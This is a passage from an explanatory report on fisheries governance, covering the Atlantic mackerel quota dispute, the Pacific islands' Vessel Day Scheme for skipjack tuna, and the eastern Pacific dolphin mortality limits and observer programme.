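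Some in the industry denied that there was a problem. In January FiskerForum's *Re-evaluation indicates mackerel has not been overfished* (2026) reported a claim that a new assessment showed the fleets had not overfished mackerel in the past. ICES had raised its estimates of past mackerel numbers, mainly because it now assumes that more of the fish die of natural causes. But the same change also raised the size the stock needs to reach and lowered the fishing pressure it can sustain. In June FiskerForum (2026) reported that the Norwegian institute had rejected the industry's conclusion that boats could safely catch far more.

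### Measures against Russia

Russia has no coast on the mackerel's range and catches most of its share on the high seas. The North-East Atlantic Fisheries Commission (NEAFC), an RFMO with six members including Russia, makes the rules there. In June 2026 the other five adopted measures that the EU had proposed. The measures limit Russia's mackerel catch in international waters to 1,495 tonnes, half a percent of the four parties' TAC, according to a European Commission statement in Perishable News' *The European Commission Welcomes NEAFC Measures on Mackerel* (2026). NEAFC members may not refuel Russian vessels that exceed the limit or take fish from them at sea. The EU, the UK and Iceland also apply the restrictions in their own waters and close their ports to Russian vessels carrying more than the permitted amount.

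Russia objected, which releases its boats from the catch limit. The members' measures can still partly constrain those boats, because others can refuse to sell them fuel or let them into port. The EU expected the measures to take effect on August 28 despite the objection. By then most of the summer feeding season was over, so the measures could do little to reduce the 2026 catch.

The measures also have a large gap, because only three members had said they would apply them in their own waters. The Commission called on its partners to do so. Norway and the Faroes both have longstanding fishing agreements with Russia and more to lose from a confrontation. The Commission says Russian vessels transfer fish at sea in the NEAFC area more than a hundred times a year without proper monitoring, and that carriers from outside NEAFC can still receive the fish. NEAFC's port controls, which predate this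 dispute, can only stop fish that a vessel tries to land in a member's port.

ICES's figures are hard to reconcile with the Commission's claim that the state of the stock is due to years of overfishing, "particularly by the Russian Federation". Russia took about 10 percent of the catch from 2010 to 2024. Its 2026 quota is about 20 percent lower than its 2024 catch, and its share rose because the others cut more. Russia is free riding on those cuts, but the coastal states had allocated themselves more than the whole TAC even before Russia's catch was counted.

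### A doubled limit for 2027

On September 30, 2026, ICES advised a catch of up to 352,938 tonnes for 2027, slightly more than double its previous advice. It put the spawning stock at 3.2 million tonnes, just above the critical limit. *Kvoteråd for pelagiske arter 2027* (2026), a summary by Norway's Havforskningsinstituttet, warns that even if everyone follows the advice, the stock has a 33 percent risk of being below the limit in 2028.

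The new stock estimate was about 17 percent higher than the 2025 one, but the advised catch was 102 percent higher, mostly because the stock had risen above the limit and the stricter rule no longer applied. The increase is only 18 percent when measured against the 299,010 tonnes that the usual rule gave a year earlier. Such a sharp threshold may be sensible for a stock in trouble, but it means that small changes in an uncertain estimate can change the advice a lot. Governments that already dislike the advice can then portray it as arbitrary.

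British fishermen took the news as proof that the four parties had been right. In *Industry welcomes mackerel stock increase* (Strong, 2026), Ian Gatt, who chairs the Scottish Pelagic Sustainability Group, says the improvement "vindicates" how they set the 2026 TAC. But that limit could barely affect the 2026 spawning stock, because mackerel spawn early in the year, before boats take most of the catch. In 2025 ICES forecast a 2026 spawning stock of 2.78 million tonnes even with no fishing in 2026. The estimate of 3.2 million must therefore mainly reflect more young fish than ICES had assumed, or a revised assessment. The Norwegian scientist responsible for mackerel, Are Salthaug, gives the countries some credit for roughly halving their catch, and that cut should help more in later years.

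In early October the six coastal states still had not agreed on how to divide the catch. Gatt called such an agreement essential, and European supermarkets were pressing for a long-term solution for mackerel and herring (Sturgeon 2026, *Retailers Warn Europe's Fishing Industry to Stop Overfishing*). The four-party deal runs through 2028 and continues after that unless a party gives a year's notice or all four agree on something else. Its members want a management procedure like the one ICCAT has for bluefin. They also asked ICES to test the effects of catches consistently 10, 20 or 30 percent above its advice, though catches have exceeded that advice by an average of 39 percent since 2010.

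### Dividing fish that may move again

Tying shares to where the fish are would remove one motive for overfishing, because a government could not increase its share by building more boats. The four parties have agreed to update a scientific report on the stock's distribution every year. But the distribution can change quickly. The proportion of the catch taken in the northern waters fell from 61 percent in 2021 to 39 percent in 2024, although catches also depend on which waters boats may enter. If shares followed the fish each year, Iceland could lose most of its quota after a few cold summers, and would have less reason to leave fish in the sea now. Fixed shares avoid that problem but start another dispute whenever the fish move. A compromise would be to base shares on an average of several years of surveys and limit how far any share can change at once.

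Side payments are another option. In the worked example, the founders could pay the newcomer $12.25 million a year not to fish and still be better off. The payment could also be money for port facilities, quota for another species or easier access to a market. The founders would do better to offer it early, before the newcomer has bought boats and built a record of catches. But a generous payment may encourage the next country to start fishing, and most ministers would be reluctant to defend to their own fishermen a payment to a rival that had ignored the scientific advice.

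Access swaps are easier to defend, since each side gets something its fleet wants. Mackerel caught in the northern North Sea in autumn are firmer and usually sell for more than those caught while feeding in summer, so a foreign fleet may give up some quota for permission to fish there. The four-party deal contains a swap of this kind. Scottish Government's *Mackerel* (2025), the text of a side agreement between the UK and Norway, covers access to waters. Transfers within the whole package raised the UK's share from 25.36 to 30.55 percent, a gain of about 15,500 tonnes in 2026. Swaps are of little use with Russia, which has no mackerel waters to offer, and the EU would need one large enough to make up for much of the quota it believes it has lost.

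## Pacific skipjack tuna: selling a fixed number of fishing days

Norway and the United Kingdom trade access to their waters for mackerel quota. Access is the main thing several Pacific island countries have to sell. Skipjack, a small tuna that is mostly canned, gather in the warm waters between Papua New Guinea and Kiribati. The island countries long had few large vessels of their own, so they licensed foreign purse seiners to catch the fish.

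Each island government used to negotiate its own fees, usually for annual licences. If one asked for more, a fleet could buy its licence from a neighbour and catch the same migratory fish there. The islands undercut one another and kept only a small part of the value of the catch. Kiribati controls 3.5 million square kilometres of ocean, yet before 2011 it generally earned less than 50 million Australian dollars a year from fishing licences, according to the Republic of Kiribati's *Fishing License Revenues in Kiribati* (2025).

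Eight countries replaced this contest with a joint limit. The Parties to the Nauru Agreement (PNA) are the Federated States of Micronesia, Kiribati, the Marshall Islands, Nauru, Palau, Papua New Guinea, Solomon Islands and Tuvalu. They made the agreement in 1982 and introduced the Vessel Day Scheme in 2007. Under the scheme they fix the number of days that purse seiners may fish in their zones each year, divide the days among themselves and sell them.

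The worked example shows why a joint limit raises the price. Suppose the six states own no boats and charge foreign vessels a yearly fee. When E vessels fish the stock, each makes $700,000 − $2,500E before the fee, so that is the most its owner will pay. If the states undercut one another until the fee is close to zero, about 280 vessels come. If they jointly offer only 140 places, vessel owners will bid up to $350,000 for each, and the states collect the whole $49 million that a sole owner of the fishery could earn.

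### How the scheme counts a day

The stated aim of PNA's *Palau Arrangement for the Management of the Western Pacific Fishery as Amended* (2025) is to help members "maximize their net economic returns from the sustainable use of tuna resources". Members meet each year to set the total allowable effort (TAE), the most days that all licensed purse seiners together may fish in the members' zones the following year. The formula for dividing the days among members is secret, but the Kiribati government says it reflects how much tuna is in each zone and where fleets fished in the past. The mackerel countries have fought over the same two principles.

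A purse seiner uses up fishing days whenever it is in a member's zone and outside port, unless it qualifies for an exemption. A vessel under 50 metres long uses half a day for each day it fishes, one of 50 to 80 metres uses one day, and a longer one uses a day and a half. If a vessel crosses from one member's zone into another's, the members split the day by the hours it spent in each. For example, a 90-metre vessel that spends 16 hours in Kiribati's waters and 8 in Tuvalu's uses one of Kiribati's days and half a day of Tuvalu's.

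Every vessel must be on a common register, and every licence must include a condition that it is void for fishing while the vessel is off the register. A satellite transmitter reports the vessel's position at least once an hour. If the transmitter fails, the crew must report by other means every four hours or stow the gear and head for port. The head of the PNA office can remove a vessel from the register for breaking the rules, but only if no member objects, so one government can protect a favoured customer.

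Members cannot save unused days for a later year, whereas ICCAT's members could save unused tuna quota. They can transfer days to one another. The smaller countries also put equal numbers of days into a pool and auction them, and buyers can use those days in any pool member's zone. Transfers are useful because the fish move a long way from year to year, and a member with too many buyers can get days from one with too few.

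A member that oversells by fewer than 100 days loses the same number the next year. If it oversells by 100 or more, it loses 120 percent of the excess, so a member that oversells by 500 days loses 600. This works like a loan of fishing days at 20 percent interest. A member can avoid the penalty by acquiring another member's unused days, and it has until January 31 of the following year to report the transfer. The scheme's text contains no fine for overselling.

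It also sets no minimum price, though it allows the members to agree on standard fees. They set a minimum in a separate memorandum, promising not to sell a day to distant-water fleets for less than a benchmark price, now $8,000.

### The limit and the money

PNA based its limit on an estimate of purse seine fishing in its members' waters in 2010. PNA's *TAE for 2025 for Purse Seine VDS* (2024) gives the 2025 limit as 44,033 days for the eight members, plus 1,000 for Tokelau, a New Zealand territory that then took part in the scheme. The decisions published in PNA's *Key documents* stop with 2025. Officials adopted a limit for 2027 in March 2026, but PNA (2026) announced it without giving the number. The limit had stayed the same for about a decade, so 44,033 days is the most likely limit for the eight members in both 2026 and 2027.

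The Western and Central Pacific Fisheries Commission (WCPFC), the region's tuna RFMO, has written the same number into its rules. Its members include the island states and the countries whose fleets buy their days. When members cannot reach consensus, most substantive decisions need a three-quarters majority in each of two groups, the island bloc (which includes Australia and New Zealand) and everyone else, so either group can block a decision. PNA's members had more freedom to act because they were deciding only about their own zones.

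The Kiribati government's figures put the eight countries' joint revenue at $160 million in 2010, $344 million in 2014 and $502 million in 2024. Other accounts describe a much steeper rise. In Saving Seafood's *PNA Tuna Fishing Nations Agree to Keep Vessel Day Managment Scheme* (2016), the members say revenue grew by more than 500 percent in six years. Growth of that size from $160 million would have brought revenue to more than $960 million, which they have never earned. They must have been counting from a much lower base. UNDP's *Pacific Power* says purse seine revenue quadrupled by 2016. Revenue rose greatly by all these accounts, mostly in the first few years. It has stayed around $500 million since 2017, so inflation has been reducing its value.

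Selling all 44,033 days at the benchmark would raise $352 million. The 2024 total comes to about $11,400 per available day, somewhat more than the $8,000 to $10,000 that the Pacific Islands news agency PINA (2026) gives as typical. The total may include some access payments that fleets do not make by the day.

Kiribati is one example of how the change affected government revenue. Fishing licences have supplied most of its revenue since about 2014, and close to 80 percent in 2015. The last column of the table is the value of the catch in Kiribati's waters multiplied by the share of that value it reports receiving.

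| Year | Catch (thousand tonnes) | Value of catch | Kiribati's share | Approximate revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 648 | $929 million | 16.7% | $155 million |
| 2018 | 402 | $683 million | 19.6% | $134 million |
| 2019 | 690 | $1,030 million | 15.4% | $159 million |
| 2022 | 238 | $448 million | 21.4% | $96 million |
| 2023 | 590 | $1,143 million | 12.7% | $145 million |
| 2024 | 260 | $444 million | 29.8% | $132 million |

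The catch depends heavily on the weather. Skipjack move east into Kiribati's waters during El Niño, when the central Pacific warms, and back toward Papua New Guinea during La Niña. Between 2023 and 2024 the value of the catch fell by 61 percent, but Kiribati's licence revenue fell by only 2 percent in Australian dollars, or about 9 percent by the table's rougher estimate. The fleets pay for days whether or not they find fish, so they carry most of the risk of a bad year. The record share in 2024 is therefore due more to a poor catch than to a better deal.

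### Why the sellers held together

The members' waters provide around half of the tuna that canneries use worldwide and about 60 percent of the supply from the western and central Pacific (PINA 2026). A large fleet that refused to pay had few other places to fish. For example, talks between Kiribati and the European Union on a new fishing agreement stalled in 2017 because they disagreed over whether the scheme should apply to European vessels. Kiribati could wait because Asian fleets kept buying days. The two sides settled in 2023, and the EU's purse seiners now buy days too.

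Fleets could have avoided the limit by buying a few days in a zone and spending the rest of their time in the pockets of high seas between the members' zones. The members responded by making it a licence condition that vessels stay out of certain pockets. PNA could enforce this by refusing licences, but only because fleets needed the zones more than the pockets. Canada had needed patrol boats and a machine gun to control fishing beyond its 200-mile line. PNA's document list includes a 2014 amendment that removed the closure for the eastern high seas.

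The members also gain from staying in. PNA's strategic plan for 2026 to 2030 says that cooperation should avoid "internal competition" and leave every member better off than it would be alone, even if some decisions favour others. Tokelau has about 1,600 people, and its 1,000 days earned it an estimated $8 million a year, nearly half its budget, until PNA ended its participation in February 2026. PINA cites vessel-tracking data showing almost no legal fishing in Tokelau's waters over the following months. Islands Business' *Tokelau loses more than 60% of fishing revenue after PNA expulsion* gives New Zealand officials' estimate of the loss between February and June.

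Iceland did well outside the mackerel agreement because it could catch the fish with its own boats. Tokelau depends on foreign vessels, whose operators probably have little reason to fish in one small zone if they can buy days in the larger ones around it. But a few months is a short test, and the fish may also have been elsewhere.

Tokelau lost its place in the scheme because the members did not want an outside government to see their confidential discussions, not because it had been caught cheating. The journalist Giff Johnson obtained letters in which Tokelau's fisheries minister told PNA that New Zealand had tightened its control over Tokelau's fisheries and wanted access to the scheme. New Zealand says nothing material has changed and supports Tokelau's return. PMN's *Tokelau loses key fisheries access as New Zealand takes over management* reports that Vanuatu has apparently taken Tokelau's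 place.

### Days or tonnes?

Most of the agreements described so far limit the catch, but the PNA limits effort, the amount of fishing, which is much easier to check. A satellite can show that a vessel spent Tuesday in Kiribati's zone, but not how many tonnes of skipjack it caught. Skippers also have no reason to hide part of their catch, because they have paid for the day and may keep all of it.

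Under an effort limit, the catch automatically rises and falls with the stock. In the worked example, 140 vessels catch 91,000 tonnes from a stock of 650,000. If a few poor years reduce the stock to 500,000 tonnes, the same vessels catch 70,000. A fixed catch limit of 91,000 tonnes would let them remove 18 percent of the smaller stock, up from 14 percent.

New Zealand nevertheless promoted catch limits to Pacific ministers in 2016. The main argument for such limits is that when only days are limited, owners can still increase how much they are able to catch each day, just as licence holders can buy bigger engines. For example, skipjack crews use floating objects that attract tuna, and these now carry satellite buoys and sensors that estimate how many fish are underneath.

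So far this fear has little support in the data. Hamer and Teears (2026) worked with the PNA office to look for effort creep in records from 2007 to 2024 (*Examining Indicators of Effort Creep in the WCPO Purse Seine Fishery*). Vessels in PNA waters still set their nets slightly less than once per day on average. The catch per set and the catch per day vary a lot but show no long-term rise. The catch per set around floating objects did climb between 1990 and about 2007, as crews switched to drifting devices they could track, but this was mostly before the scheme began.

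Catches could have stayed stable despite better technology if the number of fish had fallen. Hamer and Teears therefore compared the skipjack catch per day with the estimated size of the stock, and again found no upward trend in PNA waters. This result depends on the 2025 stock assessment. The same comparison using the 2022 assessment had shown an increase of about 2 percent a year. Over 16 years, that would make each day 37 percent more effective, and the members would have to cut the limit to about 32,000 days to keep fishing pressure constant. The scheme requires them to act if they observe such an increase, but they have not changed the limit.

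### Excused days and discounts

Days are easy to count only if everyone agrees on what a fishing day is. The members originally planned to charge for all time spent in a zone. As prices rose, owners persuaded them to excuse days on which a vessel could not fish, such as those lost to a breakdown or spent sailing to port with a full hold. At the benchmark price, every thousand excused days cost the members $8 million. Oddly, a vessel can also have a day excused for putting out a floating device if it does no other fishing, even though the scheme defines putting one out as fishing. Every purse seiner must carry an observer, who is supposed to verify several of these claims.

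Skippers' logbooks are a poor guide to which days should be excused, because since about 2010 crews have increasingly recorded time spent searching for fish as time in transit. Hamer and Teears therefore use satellite positions to estimate fishing days, and their count is higher than the scheme's. The gap is a reason to look more closely at the records of excused days, but it doesn't prove cheating, because Hamer and Teears don't receive those records. The scheme also leaves out archipelagic waters, the enclosed seas among a country's islands, although purse seiners fish in those of Papua New Guinea and Solomon Islands.

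A more serious problem is that the members cannot sell all their days. According to PNA's *VDS Review*, the terms for an independent study of the scheme, a significant percentage goes unused each year, and some members think the scheme has become a "buyer's market". In the worked example, a minimum fee of $250,000 would attract 180 vessels. If the states had 200 places to sell, 20 would stay empty, and any state could fill its own by charging slightly less than the others. Scarcity would then no longer support the price, and the members would have to rely on one another's promises to charge the minimum fee. The temptation to undercut grows toward the end of the year, because days still unsold on December 31 become worthless.

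Kiribati also has few customers. China, South Korea and Taiwan together provided about two-thirds of its licence revenue from 2020 to 2024, so losing any one of them would leave it with many days to sell.

The benchmark applies only to distant-water fleets, and members can legally charge less through a separate agreement, the Federated States of Micronesia Arrangement. Under this arrangement, a vessel sponsored by one member can use that member's days in the other members' zones for an additional fee. The sponsor sometimes charges well below $8,000 a day because it gets jobs or investment in return and is sure to sell its days. Another member may then have the vessel fishing in its waters while its own days go unsold. These vessels account for a large and growing share of the fishing. Members value the arrangement as a way to build domestic fleets, and their ministers were still reviewing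 it in June 2026.

The independent study is supposed to examine all this, along with the excused days and the differences between members' transfer rules. PNA asked consultants to apply by the end of November 2025. A draft was due in August 2026 and the final report is due in 2027. By mid-November 2026, PNA had not published any findings.

### Beyond the members' zones

Fishing on the high seas weakens the scheme, and the members are partly responsible. WCPFC fairly strictly limits fishing by most distant-water fleets in the eastern high seas, but it sets no limits there for vessels registered in small island states, and their fleet has grown. In some years, vessels can fish for several thousand days on the high seas without paying the members. According to Hamer and Teears, purse seine catches rose by 24 percent outside PNA waters and 2 percent inside them between 2021–22 and 2023–24. The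 difference may be temporary, since catches in both areas have grown by about 1 percent a year since 2007. The figure for catches outside PNA waters also includes other countries' zones, not just the high seas. In 2024 the members asked their office for ways to tighten access to the high seas.

PNA's members have had less success with longliners, which set long lines of baited hooks for larger and more valuable tuna. PNA has a separate day scheme for these boats, but Kiribati stayed out until 2019 and tried limiting the catch instead. Longline catches in its waters dropped from 18,000 tonnes in 2016 to 1,000 in 2018, mostly because of this policy change, and the fleets evidently could fish elsewhere. Kiribati then joined the day scheme because catch limits required more monitoring than it could yet provide. WCPFC itself finds the data from longline and high-seas fisheries inconsistent, Pita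 Ligaiula writes for PINA. In March 2026 PNA's members tightened the registration of longliners.

Warming may move more of the skipjack out of the members' waters. Scientists expect the fish to shift east as the ocean warms, much as they do now during El Niño. Papua New Guinea and the other western members would then have less to sell, while Kiribati might gain until the fish moved on into the high seas. Members already update their shares with recent data, so these can change as the fish move, which the mackerel countries have never managed. But the western members would have to accept smaller shares year after year, and transfers only help with temporary changes.

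### What the United States pays for

American purse seiners fish under a 1988 treaty that covers 16 Pacific countries, including PNA's members. In the latest renegotiation, completed in June 2024, the United States agreed to raise its yearly contribution from $21 million to $60 million for ten years. American vessel owners also buy fishing days.

The US government's money comes under an economic assistance agreement and partly buys good relations with the islands, so it is a poor guide to what a day of fishing is worth. Relying on it also exposes the islands to American budget politics. The payment for 2024 arrived only in August 2025, according to the Pacific Islands Forum Fisheries Agency (FFA, 2025). The payment for 2026 came in mid-July (Islands Business, *Pacific Island parties receive $50.42 million under US Tuna Treaty*, 2026). Bargaining as a group still helped the smaller countries,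 since few could have negotiated with the United States on equal terms alone.

### Conservation or income?

Skipjack are in good condition. The spawning stock has been roughly stable since about 2010, and WCPFC's scientists judge that fleets are not overfishing any of the region's four main tuna stocks. The commission aims to keep the skipjack stock at about half its unfished size.

The day limit probably contributed little to this. Skipjack grow and breed quickly, and they were not overfished when the scheme began. The members set the limit at the level of fishing in 2010 and have not sold all their days, so the limit has rarely forced anyone to stop. The price may have had more effect. In the worked example, a fee of $250,000 cuts the fleet from 280 vessels to 180 without any cap, because owners who cannot cover it stay away. The number of purse seiners working in the scheme has fallen,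 while the total catch has stayed about the same. Without the scheme, cheap licences could well have attracted a larger fleet, but nobody can say how much larger.

The scheme mainly raised the islands' income. That gives governments a reason to look after the stock in the long run, and a reason to resist rules that would leave them with less to sell. In March 2023 Kiribati announced that it would reopen the Phoenix Islands Protected Area, a vast marine reserve whose closure had made Kiribati's waters less attractive to foreign fleets. WCPFC later halved the annual period when purse seiners may not fish around floating devices. INFOFISH's *Nations agree on revised tuna strategy but concerns over vessel monitoring remains* reports that Glen Holmes of Pew Charitable Trusts expected this to bring the islands "much higher economic returns" from selling days, and accepted that the science allowed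 it.

As WCPFC prepared to vote on a harvest strategy for skipjack, PNA wanted it to be non-binding, according to PINA's *WCPFC to vote on skipjack harvest strategy* (2022). The commission adopted an interim management procedure that year and another in 2025. If the stock declined, the procedure's formula could call for less fishing, and PNA members would then have to decide whether to withdraw fishing days that their budgets depend on.

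## Eastern Pacific tuna and dolphins: observers on every large vessel

In the eastern Pacific, governments put an observer on every large purse seiner to count the dolphins that die in tuna nets. The Pacific islands can check their limit on fishing days by satellite, but counting dolphin deaths requires someone on board. The Inter-American Tropical Tuna Commission (IATTC), the region's tuna RFMO, runs the programme for 14 parties, including Mexico, Ecuador and the United States.

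In the eastern Pacific, large yellowfin tuna swim beneath herds of dolphins. Dolphins surface to breathe, so crews look for them, chase the herd with speedboats and set the net around dolphins and tuna together. Tuna caught this way are bigger and sell for more than those caught by other methods. This method supplied 69 percent of the purse seine catch of yellowfin in 2024, according to IATTC's *Report on the International Dolphin Conservation Program* (2025).

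Getting the dolphins out of the net is the hard part. The vessel reverses, in a manoeuvre called backdown, until the far edge of the net sinks and the dolphins can escape over it while the tuna stay deeper. If the net collapses or billows into a canopy, dolphins get caught underneath and drown.

### A limit for each vessel

Governments agreed on individual vessel limits in the voluntary La Jolla Agreement of 1992. A binding treaty, the Agreement on the International Dolphin Conservation Program, replaced it in February 1999. The parties allow the whole fleet 5,000 dolphin deaths a year, hold back 100 for special cases and divide the rest among the vessels that apply:

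vessel limit = 4,900 ÷ number of vessels.

In 2024 there were 119 vessels, so each could kill up to 41 dolphins. A vessel that reaches its limit has to stop setting on dolphins for the rest of the year, though it can still catch tuna in other ways. As with a catch share, no skipper can use up another's allowance. Vessels normally forfeit their limit if they have not used it by April 1. Each of the seven main dolphin stocks also has a yearly cap.

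Observers sail on every trip by a purse seiner that can carry more than 363 tonnes, and they report dolphin deaths every week. The treaty bars smaller purse seiners from setting their nets around dolphins. An International Review Panel, which includes governments, industry and environmental groups, examines the observers' records and refers possible infractions to the vessel's government.

At two meetings in 2024, the panel reviewed 1,125 trips and 11,156 dolphin sets. It found no vessel that had kept setting after reaching its limit. It referred eight other possible infractions: four trips with a captain missing from the approved list, two without a required floodlight and two cases of interference with an observer. By late September 2025, none had led to a penalty. Ecuador dismissed three of its six because erasures or amendments in the paperwork made it unusable as evidence. The two interference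 cases, neither of them Ecuador's, were still under investigation. The panel has the same weakness as NAFO's inspectors, which is that only the flag state can punish violations.

### What brought the deaths down?

The table uses IATTC's figures. Those up to 1992 are estimates from a sample of observed trips, while later ones are mostly direct counts.

| Year | Dolphin deaths | Sets with no deaths | Sets with a net collapse |
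|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 132,169 | 38% | 29% |
| 1989 | 98,451 | 45% | 30% |
| 1990 | 53,874 | 54% | 30% |
| 1991 | 27,127 | 62% | 25% |
| 1992 | 15,539 | 73% | 22% |
| 1993 | 3,601 | 84% | 13% |
| 1998 | 1,876 | 90% | 5% |
| 2024 | 859 | 96% | 0.4% |

Vessels with dolphin mortality limits killed 942 dolphins in 2025 and another 585 by late July 2026, according to IATTC's *Review of Dolphin Mortality Limits (DMLs) for 2025 and 2026* (2026). The usual comparison with 1986 slightly exaggerates the programme's success, because that was the worst year since at least 1979. Only an estimated 13,488 dolphins were killed in 1983, but the 2024 figure is still 94 percent lower than that.

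Most of the fall in dolphin deaths came before the vessel limits. Deaths dropped by 88 percent between 1986 and 1992, as crews improved their gear and technique. In 1990 the largest American canners stopped buying tuna caught by setting nets around dolphins, and the United States banned yellowfin from some countries whose fleets killed too many dolphins. Deaths fell by 45 percent that year and by half the next. Market pressure probably contributed a lot to this decline, although the yearly totals don't show how much came from it and how much from better technique.

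The limits took effect in 1993, and dolphin deaths fell by 77 percent in one year. Better equipment can hardly explain the drop, because major equipment failures affected 8.9 percent of sets in 1992 and 9.4 percent in 1993. Backdown took about as long as before. Yet net collapses fell by two fifths, which suggests that skippers took more care, perhaps by passing up sets in strong currents.

Observers alone had not been enough to prevent frequent dolphin deaths. The 1986 percentages come from trips with an IATTC observer on board, and dolphins died in 62 percent of those sets. Crews may have been even less careful on unobserved trips, so observers could have had some effect that these figures don't show. By 1993, a vessel could lose its right to set on dolphins based on the observer's count. A limit of a few dozen dolphins would also have little effect if skippers did the counting.

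Trade rules still add pressure. The US National Marine Fisheries Service (NMFS 2026) renewed permission for seven countries to export eastern Pacific yellowfin to the United States after reviewing documents from their governments and information from IATTC. Under the treaty, tuna qualifies as "dolphin-safe" if no dolphin died or was seriously injured in the set that caught it. The US definition, quoted in *Agreement on the International Dolphin Conservation Program (AIDCP)*, also excludes tuna from any trip on which the crew deliberately set a net around dolphins. The US label therefore encourages crews to avoid setting nets around dolphins but, unlike the vessel limit, does not reward them for releasing dolphins unharmed.

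The limit on dolphin deaths no longer constrains most vessels. The average vessel killed 9.5 dolphins in 2025 and was allowed 45. The parties have nevertheless kept the fleet's limit at 5,000, more than five times the number it kills.

### Did the dolphins recover?

The northeastern offshore spotted dolphin and eastern spinner dolphin stocks suffered most. With so few reported deaths, both should have grown steadily. In *Depletion of spotted and spinner dolphins in the eastern tropical Pacific* (2007), Wade, Watters and colleagues modelled possible reasons they had not recovered as expected. A year later US government biologists reported that both stocks were increasing. In *Study shows eastern tropical pacific ocean dolphin populations improving* (2008), their colleague Lisa Ballance called the estimates encouraging and consistent with recovery.

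The United States stopped its surveys after 2006. IATTC's *Data Available for Assessing Dolphin Population Status* concludes that no reliable indicator of abundance remains. Later accounts still describe the stocks as depleted or not recovering, but there is no newer count to confirm or refute this.

*Sustainable Fisheries Management and the Welfare of Bycaught and Entangled Cetaceans* lists the hypothesis that observers under-report deaths, but under-reporting is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Observers counted 300 dead eastern spinners in 2024, from a stock last estimated at about 790,000. Biologists commonly assume that a depleted dolphin population can grow by up to 4 percent a year, or about 31,600 animals for a stock of this size. Observers would have to miss about 99 of every 100 deaths in the nets for those deaths to cancel that growth.

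Deaths that observers could not see are more plausible. A calf that loses its mother during the chase may die hours later, far from the vessel. If each of the 10,554 dolphin sets in 2024 had killed one calf this way, the true toll would have been about 13 times the official one. In *Declines in reproductive output in two dolphin populations*, Gerrodette, Perryman and Cramer (2008) used aerial photographs from 1987 to 2003 to measure how many adults had calves. According to ScienceBlog's *dolphin population stunted by fishing activities*, they found a strong link between the amount of fishing in a year and reproduction among spotted dolphins. Changes in the ecosystem could also have held the stocks back.

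*Scientific experiment to evaluate dolphin cow-calf separation during purse seine fishing operations* (Pearson, Castro and colleagues, 2024) describes an attempt to use drones to test whether calves are separated from their mothers during fishing. Working on a Mexican vessel in 2024, the team filmed 36 sets and followed calves in all of them. Tuna industry groups are paying for the work. Other scientists are trying to estimate the number of dolphins from how many close relatives they find among sampled animals, as CCSBT does for southern bluefin. In 2026 IATTC's *Dolphin Phase I Genetics report* found that skin swabs can be used to identify parents and offspring, and recommended proceeding cautiously.

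Ballance et al. (2021) argue in *The Tuna-Dolphin Problem* that the cost of full observer coverage is one reason there is too little money for population surveys. The parties know almost exactly how many dolphins die in the nets, but they don't know whether the dolphin stocks are growing.

### What partial coverage misses

IATTC requires observers on only 5 percent of longline fishing, and most members failed to meet even that from 2015 to 2018. *An evaluation of Regional Fisheries Management Organization at-sea compliance monitoring* (Ewell, Hocevar and colleagues, 2020), which compares 17 RFMOs, cites this finding. Longliners are harder to cover because they are numerous and can stay at sea for months. But the gap between IATTC's longline and purse seine fleets also reflects what governments were willing to demand. Purse seine owners needed observers to keep fishing on dolphins and to keep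 their export markets.

Low observer coverage produces misleading estimates if crews behave differently when someone is watching. Suppose a fleet makes 100 trips, five of them with an observer. Crews discard 2 tonnes of fish on each observed trip and 10 tonnes on each of the others. Scientists who scale up from the observed trips will estimate 200 tonnes of discards, but the true figure is 960. More coverage reduces the error, but the estimate stays too low as long as skippers know which trips are observed.

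Full coverage removes this bias, but it also leaves no unobserved trips to show how large the bias was. Comparing observers' notes with skippers' logbooks provides some evidence. In the western Pacific, observers' reports of inaccurate logbook entries for discarded target species equalled 40 percent of trip reports in 2013 and 20 percent in 2017. Those skippers misreported even with an observer on board, and without one, the logbook would have been the main record of discards.

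The pandemic might have provided a better test of whether crews take less care without an observer aboard. WCPFC, which requires an observer on every purse seiner in its tropical waters, suspended the rule in 2020. The dolphin programme granted exemptions from its observer requirement under memoranda listed by IATTC and dated from March 2020 to December 2022. Its estimate of dolphin deaths reached 965 in 2022, the most since 2014. But IATTC had to estimate the deaths on unobserved trips, so we cannot tell from the total whether crews took less care on those trips. We would need an independent record, such as video, to judge that.

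Most other RFMOs have observer rules closer to IATTC's longline rules than to its dolphin programme. Of the 17 RFMOs that Ewell and colleagues examined, 14 had some observer policy in January 2019, but only three, including NAFO with its exemptions, required an observer on every fishing vessel. The comparison covers written rules, so actual coverage may be lower. *Performance of regional fisheries management organizations* found that more than two thirds of RFMO-managed fisheries had no regional observer coverage.

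### Bribes, threats and deaths

An observer usually works alone and may live for months among people whose income depends on the observer's report. The dolphin programme's review panel once considered the case of an observer who was offered $5,000 not to report fishing in a closed area, and who described repeated verbal abuse by the captain. Law Insider's *review of observer data* reproduces the panel's account. The case came to light because the observer reported it, and an observer who took a bribe would leave no such record.

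Official reports also describe crews in the western Pacific asking observers not to report violations. Observers there reported intimidation or obstruction on 5.5 percent of trips in 2013 and 1.5 percent in 2017. Crews may have started treating observers better, but reports would also fall if observers became more afraid to make them.

Ewell and colleagues list seven observers who died or disappeared in suspicious or unexplained circumstances between 2010 and 2018. Charlie Lasisi of Papua New Guinea vanished from a vessel in 2010, and his body was later found bound with chains. Keith Davis, an American, disappeared in 2015 while monitoring transfers of fish at sea for IATTC, after documenting illegal activity. Edison Valencia disappeared in 2018 from an Ecuadorian vessel in the dolphin programme. The Association for Professional Observers, which supplied the cases and employed one of the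 paper's authors, believes many others go unreported. In 2019 only four of the 17 RFMOs had a set procedure for responding to an observer's death or disappearance.

A captain can also easily pressure an observer if the vessel's owner controls the observer's pay, travel or lodging, and Ewell and colleagues want RFMOs to forbid such control. In the dolphin programme, vessel owners pay into a common fund. IATTC supplied the observers for 60 percent of trips in 2024, national programmes for 37 percent, and WCPFC for the rest. This mix allows a useful check, because a national programme that was lenient with its own fleet should report fewer dolphin deaths than IATTC's observers do on similar trips.

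Even this well-established programme has trouble paying its bills. Observers now collect much of their data for IATTC's general tuna management, and governments disagree about how much of the cost IATTC should pay. The governments failed to approve a full 2026 budget in August 2025. In October they agreed to raise vessel fees, pay observers more and make a one-off use of savings. IATTC's *Note from the Chairperson*, written for the August 2026 meeting, still lists the division of costs as unresolved.

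### What cameras can replace

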